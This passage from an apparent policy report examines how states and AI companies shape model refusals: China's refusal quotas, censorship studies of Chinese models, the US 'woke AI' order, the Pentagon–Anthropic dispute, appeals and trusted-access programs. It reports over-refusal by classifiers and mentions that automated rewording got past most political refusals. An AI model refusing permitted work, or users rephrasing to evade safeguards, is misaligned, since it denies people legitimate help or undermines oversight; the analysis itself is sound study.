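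The scheme has drawbacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must now staff the queue of alerts themselves. If the customer is responsible for the misuse, as a front company for foreign spies might be, the alerts go to the culprits. Employees also gain little privacy, since their employer now receives the alerts about them.

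Anthropic still operates the detection, and The Stack notes that monitoring remains compulsory. If the company added a category, its systems could search every customer's storage for it. The bank would at least see the resulting flags and could ask what they were for, but someone with a personal Claude account cannot use the scheme.

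## How do states use law and purchasing power to set what models refuse?

A government can influence what models refuse to say about politics or its own conduct by passing laws or by using its position as a customer. China has used law to make companies add political refusals, while the United States has used its purchasing power, mostly to make companies remove refusals and limits that officials disliked.

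### China's list of risks and quotas

China's rules for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment before release. The rules did not explain how to test a model, but a national standards committee did in February 2024, in a technical document called TC260-003. According to the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the document included a keyword library, a bank of test questions and a separate bank for testing refusals. Its successor, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), took effect in November 2025.

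The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk, at least | Test questions per risk, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, undermining national unity, promoting terrorism or pornography | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 100 | 50 |
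| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | – | 20 |
| Rights of others | 7 | Defamation, breach of privacy | – | 20 |
| Needs of special services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information | – | 20 |

The first group lists terrorism, which most countries' rules also cover, alongside harm to the national image, which could include almost any criticism of the government. The group's last entry is other content that the law prohibits, so new laws can extend the list without anyone editing it.

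A company needs at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. It then has to pass three tests:

- **Safe content.** Testers put at least 1,000 of the questions to the model, and at least 90% of its answers must be free of all 31 risks.
- **Required refusals.** The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, covering the first two groups. Testers sample at least 300, and the model must refuse at least 95%.
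- **Excessive refusals.** The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and heroic martyrs. Testers again sample at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

The third test limits false positives, and it uses a larger sample than the roughly 80 benign prompts in the nuclear classifier's published test. A model that wrongly refused 8% of the questions it should answer would pass less than one time in twenty. But the company writes the questions. It can fill this bank with questions that have an approved answer, such as when the People's Republic was founded, and put the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 in the bank of questions the model should refuse. The limit therefore protects users from mistaken refusals of permitted questions about China, but doesn't protect their access to forbidden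 subjects.

China divides the work in almost the reverse way from the nuclear project, in which the NNSA supplied the indicators and Anthropic wrote the rules. The Chinese state sets the categories and pass rates, and it partly determines the consequences by requiring services to suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited content. Companies supply the indicators, in the form of keywords and test questions.

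Companies also helped write the standard. About 40 organisations drafted it, including DeepSeek, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Alibaba, whose Qwen team made Qwen3Guard, took part through its cloud company.

The standard is formally a recommendation, and CSET's editor doubts that the government can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely. But it is meant to support the registration that services need before launch. CEIAS, a research institute on Asia, counts 611 services registered by November 2025. The regulator also checks services afterwards, and in its report on a 2025 campaign it praised companies that had improved their recognition models to block politically sensitive content more accurately.

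### What Chinese models refuse

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, usually in 100 separate conversations each. They took the subjects from events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media, reports by Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8%.

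Some answers were worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for nuclear weapons technology. A reader who didn't know about Liu would have had no reason to suspect censorship.

Pan and Xu checked other explanations for the refusals. The language of the question made much less difference than the model's origin, whereas asking in English should have removed most refusals if Chinese-language training data had caused them. The gap between Chinese and non-Chinese models also mostly closed on 30 less sensitive topics, where it should have persisted if the Chinese models were simply weaker or more prone to refuse. ChatGLM, which refused least, was the only Chinese model whose version predated the 2023 rules, but it was also developed at a university, which could explain its low refusal rate equally well. These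 findings don't prove that regulation caused the refusals. Only DeepSeek and GPT-4o were tested as late as 2025, and the other results come from 2023, before either version of the standard.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a better-controlled experiment on newer models. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as drafting a criticism of a policy or organising a petition. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, which differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The four Chinese models (DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max) refused 86.1% of the English requests set in China, 24.0% of those set abroad and 28.5% of those set in invented places. In one example, Kimi gave detailed help with a petition in Canada, but for Chinese cities it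 pointed the user to official channels.

The models also refused 59.7% of requests to organise people, compared with 32.6% of requests to express an opinion. They refused 53.7% of mobilisation requests even when the user wanted to support the government. Earlier research found a similar pattern on Chinese social media, where censors tolerated much criticism but suppressed posts that could mobilise people.

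However, the models also refused about 42% of requests that only criticised the government, which is stricter than that pattern predicts. Confusion doesn't explain this, because when Liu and colleagues asked the models to classify the requests instead of answering them, three of the four correctly distinguished criticism from organising about 95% of the time. One plausible reason is that a company risks punishment if its model allows too much, while the 5% limit on excessive refusals applies only to questions the company chose itself. Liu and colleagues could not separate this from two other explanations, general caution learned in safety training and the influence of the training data.

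The American models in the experiment refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of the others, though no American law requires this. The models may have learned that political organising in China is dangerous for the user, or absorbed the pattern from Chinese text. A difference between countries in a model's refusals therefore does not by itself show that a government asked for it. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, likewise found that Western, Chinese and Russian models withheld some information about political figures, mostly in ways tailored to the provider's home audience.

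The way researchers count also changes the result. In Chinese, 23% of the models' political replies avoided helping without refusing, compared with 2% in English. A study that counted only refusals would have missed many of these replies. An average over many subjects can hide the pattern altogether. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that DeepSeek refused about 2.5% of a broad set of English prompts between July and September 2025, less than the 3.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. DeepSeek's refusals were concentrated on subjects such as freedom of speech in China.

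### Filters outside the model

Part of the censorship happens in separate filters, similar to the input and output classifiers that Anthropic uses against weapons. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) tested five Chinese chat services in March 2025. They wrote 80 sensitive questions, translated each into English and simplified and traditional Chinese, and asked each of the 240 versions five times. They also recorded the traffic between the browser and the server, which revealed text that users never saw.

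Baidu's service blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14. These figures exclude refusals by the model itself, so Doubao's low number does not show that it answered freely. Some filters stopped the question before the model began to answer. Others let the model write much or all of an answer and then replaced it with an error message. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the screen showed a content warning.

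That is a false positive by almost any standard, including China's, which requires models to answer questions that are not obviously extreme or designed to produce illegal content. China's standard may even encourage companies to rely on filters, because its 90% test applies to the model's unprocessed output. Up to one answer in ten may therefore contain a prohibited risk, and the company needs another way to catch it before users see it.

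Who can remove a restriction depends on where it is applied. Someone who downloads a Chinese model and runs it on their own computer avoids the company's filters, but still gets any refusals the model learned in training. Those refusals are also fairly easy to get around. In preliminary tests by Liu and colleagues, automated rewording produced an answer to 74.5% of the political requests that the Chinese models had first refused in English.

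### The order against "woke AI"

The United States has no comparable list for the public market, but the federal government is a very large customer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed the order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should put accuracy first and admit uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" means that it should not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

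Some of the order's complaints concern refusals, such as a model that would not produce images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for other races. The order is framed as a purchasing rule and says that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But a company that sells much the same model to government and private customers may find it simplest to change the model for both.

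The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their procedures. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts. They must also ask sellers for a way for users to report bad outputs and for documents such as an acceptable use policy and a description of the model. Under the order, a seller that breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for removing its model.

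The American order is much narrower than China's standard and much vaguer about what counts as a failure. It has no question bank or pass rate for neutrality, so a seller has to guess what an official would find ideological, and the easiest response is to avoid whatever the current administration dislikes. Companies have begun to measure neutrality themselves. Anthropic, for example, reports a score of 94% for Claude on its own test of political even-handedness (Fortune, 2026).

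The order allows a developer to build in a partisan judgment if the user asks for it or can readily see it. A developer may also show compliance by disclosing its system prompt (standing instructions to the model) or its specifications. These provisions give companies a reason to publish their rules, which would help critics of any administration.

### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

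In 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic remove two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic had held a $200 million Pentagon contract since July 2025. It had relaxed many terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) recounts the events from a later court opinion. In January Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept such a term, and Amodei refused on the 26th.

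The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply chain risk. The formal decision followed on 3 March. The label keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and stops contractors from using it in their work for the department. The United States had normally reserved such labels for companies from countries it regards as adversaries.

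The Pentagon's case rests on democratic authority. Congress and the courts decide which weapons and which kinds of surveillance are lawful, and elected leaders choose among the lawful options. If a supplier can forbid some of those options, unelected people are making military policy. The administration accused Anthropic of this, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). A commander who relies on a model also needs to know that it won't refuse in the middle of an operation.

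Amodei replied that today's models are too unreliable to control weapons without a human, and that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. The government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can combine these into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. In court, Anthropic argued that the department could buy from another company if it was dissatisfied. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer called this the less intrusive measure that Congress requires agencies to consider first. The government's lawyer answered that the department had to act quickly because it no longer trusted Anthropic and saw a "very real prospect of new red lines".

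The democratic argument is strong for weapons, because voters would not want each manufacturer to set its own rules of war. It is weaker for domestic surveillance, because most voters would never learn about it and it can make it harder for the public to hold the government to account. In either case, the argument supports the Pentagon's right to buy a different model, but it does much less to justify telling other companies what they may use.

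### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the labels in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. It filed the California lawsuit on 9 March.

| | Federal court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from a 2018 act on procurement security |
| Interim ruling | 26 March: suspended the label | 8 April: left the label in force |
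| Decision | 27 August: label unlawful | 25 September: label upheld, 2–1 |
| Latest known step | Permanent block on the measures | 13 October: Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin left the Pentagon free to drop Claude but not to use its other powers to punish a company that had rejected its terms and criticised it in public (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The Supreme Court made a similar distinction between persuasion and coercion in *NRA v. Vullo*.

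The Washington court was more deferential from the start. In April, according to MeriTalk, it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military purchases during a war. In September the majority held that the department had good grounds to see Claude as a security risk. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

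That reasoning matters for refusal classifiers because a company can update one overnight so that a model stops helping with a task its customer considers lawful. If that possibility is enough to make a supplier a security risk, every AI company that controls its own safeguards could receive the same label. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now have less idea of what might count as a risk. Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

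In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

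### OpenAI's classifiers inside the Pentagon

Hours after Trump's order against Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The contract allows the models to be used for all lawful purposes, as Hegseth had demanded. OpenAI nevertheless said it had limits against using them for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

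OpenAI relies partly on technology to hold the state to these limits. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI controls the safeguards, and not on weapons or other devices in the field. The company said it could run and update classifiers to check whether anyone crosses the limits, and that employees with security clearances would stay involved.

Critics attacked the wording within hours. The published clause on weapons applied only where law, regulation or department policy required human control, so the department could loosen the limit by changing its own policy. The clause on surveillance ruled out "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information, which suggested that monitoring under some constraint was acceptable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and the two sides added language in early March. The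 new text prohibits intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. It also mentions commercially bought data, where Amodei had worried about a gap.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was not satisfied with the wording. Intelligence agencies have long described the collection of Americans' messages as incidental to spying on foreigners, so a ban on intentional surveillance may still allow much of it. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" also lets the government rely on its own reading of those laws.

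A classifier can't easily make up for vague wording. Suppose an analyst asks the model to search a set of phone records for people who visited the same five addresses. The request looks the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to American protesters, and whether or not a court has approved the search. The classifier would need information about where the data came from and under what authority, which the analyst's agency holds. Anthropic's cyber classifier has a similar problem with penetration testers, but there the company can decide to block when in doubt. At the Pentagon, blocking a lawful request might conflict with the promise to allow all lawful uses.

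It is also unclear how OpenAI's control over its classifiers differs from the power that the Washington court considered reasonable to fear. Altman reportedly told staff that the government would not force the company to make a model do a task it refused. If so, the Pentagon in practice allowed OpenAI some of what it had refused to put in writing for Anthropic. The reason may be that OpenAI agreed that the law sets the limits, or that officials trusted it more.

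### What outsiders can see

China's regulator and the Pentagon pushed companies in opposite directions, and both pushes are easiest to see where someone wrote the rule down.

| Instrument | Direction of pressure | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's standard | Add refusals, with a limit on excess | Categories, quotas and pass rates | Companies' keywords and test questions |
| Order on "woke AI" | Remove refusals and answers that officials consider ideological | The two principles and the guidance | How agencies judge a particular model |
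| The Pentagon's "any lawful use" | Remove limits on the state | The demand and Anthropic's two limits | Most of the contract terms |
| OpenAI's agreement | Allow all lawful uses, with limits the company enforces | Selected clauses | The classifiers' rules, and whether they have ever blocked anything |

People could argue about Anthropic's two limits because the company had put them in a contract and defended them in public. If it had only trained a classifier to block surveillance requests, the Pentagon could have asked for a higher threshold, and nobody outside would have known the limit had weakened. Refusals that a state adds are also easier to identify when they are written down. Anyone can point to the phrase in China's standard about harming the national image, while Liu and colleagues needed hundreds of prompts to find out how models treat a petition.

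Influence that reaches a model through its training data doesn't show up in published categories. Fortune describes a study in *Nature* that found more than three million Chinese-language documents from state-coordinated media in CulturaX, a public training dataset. Several Claude and GPT models could reproduce distinctive phrases from such media at rates of 3% to nearly 10%. No government ordered these companies to refuse anything, and the material could influence answers without any change to a classifier policy.

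## How can users, researchers and companies contest a category?

A user who disagrees with a refusal can rarely find out whether a government was involved. She can still complain to the company, and companies have changed the rules behind refusals when enough people complained.

### Complaining about a block or a ban

When Claude's safeguards block a request, the user sees a notice and can send feedback, but the notice may not help much. *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, quotes one that mentions restrictions on cyber content and includes the advice "Try a less sensitive prompt." Attackers do the same thing when looking for a jailbreak. When one Cursor user applied for an exemption, Anthropic replied that the application had to go through Cursor, whose staff said they were still working on it.

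Anthropic (2026) told a customer by email that cybersecurity users it has already vetted can report a suspected false positive on a form, and that staff will review the specific block. The company doesn't appear to promise ordinary users the same.

People whose accounts Anthropic has closed have a clearer route. They can submit an appeal form, and members of an organisation whose account is on hold can request a review. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) counts 690,000 bans, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 reversals in the first half of 2025. That is roughly one appeal for every 20 bans, and about 3% of appeals succeeded. These figures predate Fable, cover every kind of violation and don't show how many bans were wrong. Many of the accounts probably belonged to spammers who opened new ones, and some honest users may not have bothered to appeal.

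OpenAI also hears appeals against bans. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on the company's forum, a cybersecurity recruiter describes using ChatGPT to screen candidates' CVs for offensive security jobs. The recruiter says OpenAI closed the account for "Cyber Abuse" and rejected the appeal with what looked like a form letter, which ruled out further appeals. The story is unconfirmed but plausible, since CVs in offensive security are full of the names of attacks, which a classifier could mistake for abuse.

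Scientists may face the same problem. Life.ru's *Anthropic закрыла учёным доступ к Claude из-за риска создания биооружия* (2026), a Russian summary of a New York Times story, reports that Anthropic blocked the accounts of several scientists whose biological research could have helped someone make a weapon. The company could not establish whether they meant any harm. A second-hand summary is weak evidence, but the usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 still lets Anthropic suspend people on suspicion. A biologist who sends Fable dozens of borderline questions to show that a category is too broad could therefore lose her account.

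### How the biology rules changed

Fable 5's biology rules are the clearest case of a company rewriting a category after release. At launch, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions because its tests suggested that the model could give malicious users significant help they could not get elsewhere. The company expected many false positives, but the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone, including people with no interest in biology, for weeks or months while it refined the classifier. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the over-blocking became a running joke.

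Anthropic announced the rewritten rules on 7 August, about two months after the launch. Users can now get Fable's help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, and doctors can get more help with clinical questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker Opus 5. It is hard to draw a line in this subject. Anthropic's own example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating the toxic parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash.

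Anthropic has described the improvement in two ways that don't mean the same thing. In August it said biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85%. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduces the next version of the model, says the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Suppose 800 of every 1,000 fallbacks at launch came from such requests and the other 200 from professional research. Under the second description, 120 of the 800 would remain, along with all 200 from research, so total fallbacks would have dropped by 68%.

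Neither version of the figure shows how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. The August announcement says only that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. Real attempts to make a weapon are so rare that the classifier could miss them all without visibly changing the 85%. The passage that IntuitionLabs quotes from the system card for the next models describes which abilities the safeguards restrict, not how often they fail. Outsiders can therefore see that the rules became more convenient, but they can't judge how much the change reduced safety.

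The experts could influence the new rules because Anthropic had asked them to comment. The announcement mentions no way for a university or a medical society to have started the review, and it doesn't include the new rules or the experts' comments. The biologists with the most detailed objections gained the least. That same month, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but researchers in biology and chemistry could still use only its Opus models for their professional work.

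The cyber rules have loosened too. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because the model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. But some of that work was high-risk under the July list, so blocking it was correct at the time. Part of the improvement therefore comes from a change in what counts as an error.

### The hidden limit on AI research

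Public anger produced a much faster change in June. Anthropic disclosed Fable's hidden limit on frontier AI development in one paragraph of a 319-page system card and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Goldman reports that the backlash began within hours of the launch and that Anthropic agreed by the next day to make the limit visible.

The critics had little else in common. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the limit "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought it strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, asked what would happen to people who build AI to study cancer. Anthropic had filed confidentially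 for a stock market listing a little over a week earlier, so it had good reason to want the argument to end quickly.

Anthropic apologised and added a notice in response to its critics, but it kept the category. The change may have made things worse for other users. Anthropic had argued that a hidden safeguard could be narrower, and its spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

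### Exceptions for professionals

A company can also leave a category unchanged and exempt certain people from it. Trusted access programs do this by giving vetted users a model with fewer blocks. This helps in fields such as penetration testing, where no rewording of the rules can separate honest work from crime.

*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that Anthropic's generally available models "block most cyber work", but Anthropic offers security professionals three tiers of access with fewer blocks. Applicants have to identify themselves, describe their work and attest to their security controls. Anthropic admits independent researchers and bug hunters only to the Defense tier. Participants must let Anthropic keep their data unless their organisation has an exemption, so many give up some privacy in exchange for fewer refusals. Some requests, such as help with writing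 ransomware, stay blocked for everyone.

The Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government, gives researchers a version of Mythos with safeguards meant for professional research. The program was by invitation at first, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now says that life scientists can apply. OpenAI has a similar scheme. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can get in researchers' way and offers less restricted service to select institutions that already have contracts with the company. OpenAI also checks applicants' identity and affiliation, and whether the research fits their institution's mission. A biologist without an institution would find it hard to meet those conditions.

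It is not always clear who decides on admission. Anthropic decides who joins the cyber program and has aimed to send its decisions within two business days. For the biology program, the company says only that it enrolled the first participants "in partnership with the US government", which could mean that officials suggested names, checked them or could veto them. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, only American organisations could use it, and the company was coordinating with the government on whom to admit next, in the US and abroad. Officials have sent AI labs 28 messages naming approved trusted partners, which suggests that the government makes the final decision in some programs.

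A person who is turned away has different options depending on who rejected her. If a federal agency did, she may be able to demand its reasons and challenge them in court. If a company did, she has roughly the rights of a customer whom a shop declines to serve. When officials advise and the company issues the rejection, she is in the weaker position even if the officials' advice was decisive.

Exceptions may also make a bad rule last longer. Large laboratories and security firms have the expertise to show that a category is too broad, and the money to make a company listen. Once an exception gives them access, they have less reason to argue for a student or a small clinic abroad.

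### Going to court in the United States

Suppose a federal health agency suggests that an AI company block questions about a family of viruses. The company agrees, and a university virologist can no longer get answers she needs. No court appears to have decided a case like hers, so this section applies general law.

The Administrative Procedure Act lets people harmed by a federal agency's action ask a court to set it aside, for instance because it was arbitrary. It also requires agencies to publish many kinds of rules in draft and take comments. But courts will usually review only a final action, one that ends the agency's deliberations and has legal consequences. An agency's suggestion has no legal consequences if the company is free to ignore it. The company's own policy is not an agency rule, so the Act doesn't require anyone to publish a draft of it.

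Some advice does count as final. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), ranchers and irrigation districts in Oregon challenged a wildlife agency's opinion that called for minimum water levels to protect endangered fish. The agency that ran the reservoirs could formally disregard the opinion, but only at serious legal risk. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. The virologist could use the same argument if the company had faced penalties for refusing. The NNSA's nuclear indicators would probably fail this test, since nothing suggests that Anthropic had to accept them.

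The June talks over Fable look much more like *Bennett*, because the Commerce Department kept the model off the market until its concerns were met. But the department was using its export powers, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts actions under those powers from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on public comment and court review. A plaintiff would have to show that the department violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its authority, which is much harder than showing that a decision was arbitrary.

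The First Amendment binds the government, not private companies. To sue the company under it, the virologist would have to show that the refusal was really the government's decision. That is hard, as *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982) shows. Nursing homes in New York had decided to move patients to cheaper care, and the state then adjusted the patients' benefits. The Supreme Court held that the state was not responsible, because private professionals had made the decisions using medical judgment, under standards the state had not set. A classifier trained on an agency's indicators does apply government standards, so the virologist has a better argument than the patients had. She would probably still lose if the company had been free to refuse the indicators.

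She could sue the officials instead, but she would have to prove that they coerced the company and that the coercion caused the model to refuse her request. Even if she won, she might not get an answer, because the company could voluntarily keep the category after a court ordered the officials to stop. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as the platform's own protected expression. An AI company would surely claim the same protection for its model's refusals.

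The company is in a much better position to sue. It knows what officials said, can show how the pressure harmed it, and can ask for an order that ends the pressure. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon's supply chain label and won in California, though it lost in Washington. But a company that wants its model back on sale may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did in June, and its users have no say in what it gives up. They also cannot easily find out what it gave up, and even a win for Protect Democracy in its freedom-of-information suit would not reveal it.

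### What European law adds

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users rights against the company, so they can invoke them without proving that a state was involved. Services that store users' content must give reasons when they restrict it or suspend an account. Online platforms, which also spread that content to the public, must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after the decision and may not use software alone to resolve them. Users can then go to an independent dispute body, though its decision doesn't bind the platform.

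These rights fit a social network much better than a chatbot, because a refusal withholds an answer rather than removing a user's post, and a private conversation isn't published. A European user would therefore have a stronger case over a closed account than over a blocked question. Even that case depends on whether a chatbot counts as a service that stores users' content, which is open to dispute. EU data protection law also gives people a right to human review of some fully automated decisions, but only if they have legal or similarly serious effects, which a single refusal rarely has.

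Even where the act applies, the state's role could stay hidden. The company must name the law or contract term behind a restriction, but if it has written an agency's suggestion into its own policy, it can truthfully cite that policy without mentioning the agency. An official who only suggests a new category doesn't have to state a legal basis or reasons. The act requires both when an authority orders a service to act against a specific illegal item, and the service must normally tell the user about the order.

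## Which checks can keep the scope from growing?

Users can usually contest a category only after a model has refused them. Other checks work earlier, by preventing a category from growing or making its growth visible. Scope creep means that a control grows beyond the purpose people accepted it for, so detecting it requires a record of that purpose. For the NNSA's nuclear classifier, the public has only a sentence or two describing the purpose.

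Growth alone doesn't prove scope creep. For example, the technology industry's shared terrorism database arguably moved closer to its stated purpose when it began to accept white supremacist material.

### Five forms of growth

| Form | Earlier case | What would reveal it | What could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New category | The terrorism database added attackers' manifestos | A change log; test prompts on subjects outside the policy | A purpose limit; a separate classifier for each purpose |
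| Wider wording | A US regulator reinterpreted a definition so that a telephone wiretap law covered broadband | A change log with the old and new text | A narrow definition; an expiry date |
| Lower threshold, or stricter training | Anthropic's retrained cyber classifier blocked more harmless coding in June 2026 | Repeated tests with borderline prompts | A published cap on wrongful refusals |
| New use of flags | A British schools project reported attempts to open blocked pages to the police | Inspection of the operator's records | A ban on reusing flags |
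| New recipient of data | The FBI forwarded chats it had received from OpenAI to the Brazilian government | Transparency reports | A ban on sharing; early deletion |

Someone who watches only the published policy will usually notice new categories and wider wording, but not the other three changes.

### Limits written in advance

A purpose limit is a clause in a statute or contract that restricts a classifier to a stated aim. For example, a contract could let Anthropic use the NNSA's indicators only to detect attempts to build nuclear weapons. Narrow wording such as "nuclear weapons design" leaves little room for growth, whereas "threats to national security" could cover a protest outside an army base. The parties to a contract can amend it in private, and a user normally can't sue to enforce a contract she didn't sign. Congress has to amend a statute in public, but regulators can stretch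 its words, as they did with broadband.

An expiry date ends a category unless officials make the case for it again, ideally with figures on what the category caught. But renewal can become routine. In 2001 Congress gave 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Expiry dates also suit some entries badly, such as a block on bomb designs, which should not lapse because a committee missed a meeting. They make more sense for later additions and for safety margins, which a company sets with a particular model's abilities in mind.

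A company can also train a separate classifier for each purpose. It then has to build, test and approve a new system to watch for a new subject, which involves more people than adding a line to a general policy. Running several large classifiers is expensive, but linear probes like Anthropic's cost little. That low cost would also make it easier for the company to add a probe without announcing it. Separate classifiers also limit the scope much less if the company stores all their flags in one file on each user.

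A ban on reusing flags could allow a flag from the nuclear classifier to lead only to a refusal and a review. The ban would face the most pressure after a tragedy like the Tumbler Ridge shooting, when people ask why the company did not call the police. Whoever controls the rule can also waive it, as the Internet Watch Foundation did for the British schools project, and a private promise does not override a subpoena. The only reliable way to keep a record from reaching new recipients is to delete it, but that also destroys evidence of slow attacks and of the classifier's mistakes.

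### Records that outsiders can check

A public change log would list every change to a policy, with its date, the old and new wording, the reason and the office that proposed it. Anthropic announces major changes in dated posts, but a reader who wants the history of one category has to piece it together. A log of rule changes alone would not have shown the June retraining, which made Fable stricter under the same written policy. The public log therefore also needs an entry for every retraining, with the error rates before and after.

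Transparency reports could cover requests to change a safeguard as well as demands for user data. OpenAI and Anthropic could state how many such requests each agency made and how many they accepted. These requests are harder to count than subpoenas, because an official may make one just by mentioning in a weekly call that a model seems too helpful on some subject. Nondisclosure terms could also keep requests out of the report. If companies had to report the counts in the same broad ranges as national security demands, a rise from 1 request to 99 would not show.

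Inspectors with security clearances can examine unpublished material, including secret indicators, thresholds and the files that flags create. Lord Macdonald's audit of the Internet Watch Foundation was an inspection of this kind, and the foundation later narrowed its remit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes regular independent audits of the leading AI companies. Auditors would see model internals and governance records and interview staff. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could work on the company's premises under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or redacted version.

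Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2, a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, gives auditors more access and lets them rely less on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception only at level 4, and Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. An inspector today could therefore miss a category that a company was determined to hide.

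Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. For a classifier, this could happen after every retraining. They note that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. When an agency helps build a classifier, it has influence too, because it can help decide who sees the secret parts. The proposal covers companies, not the agencies that advise them, so auditors might see only one side of the correspondence.

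### Committing to a secret list

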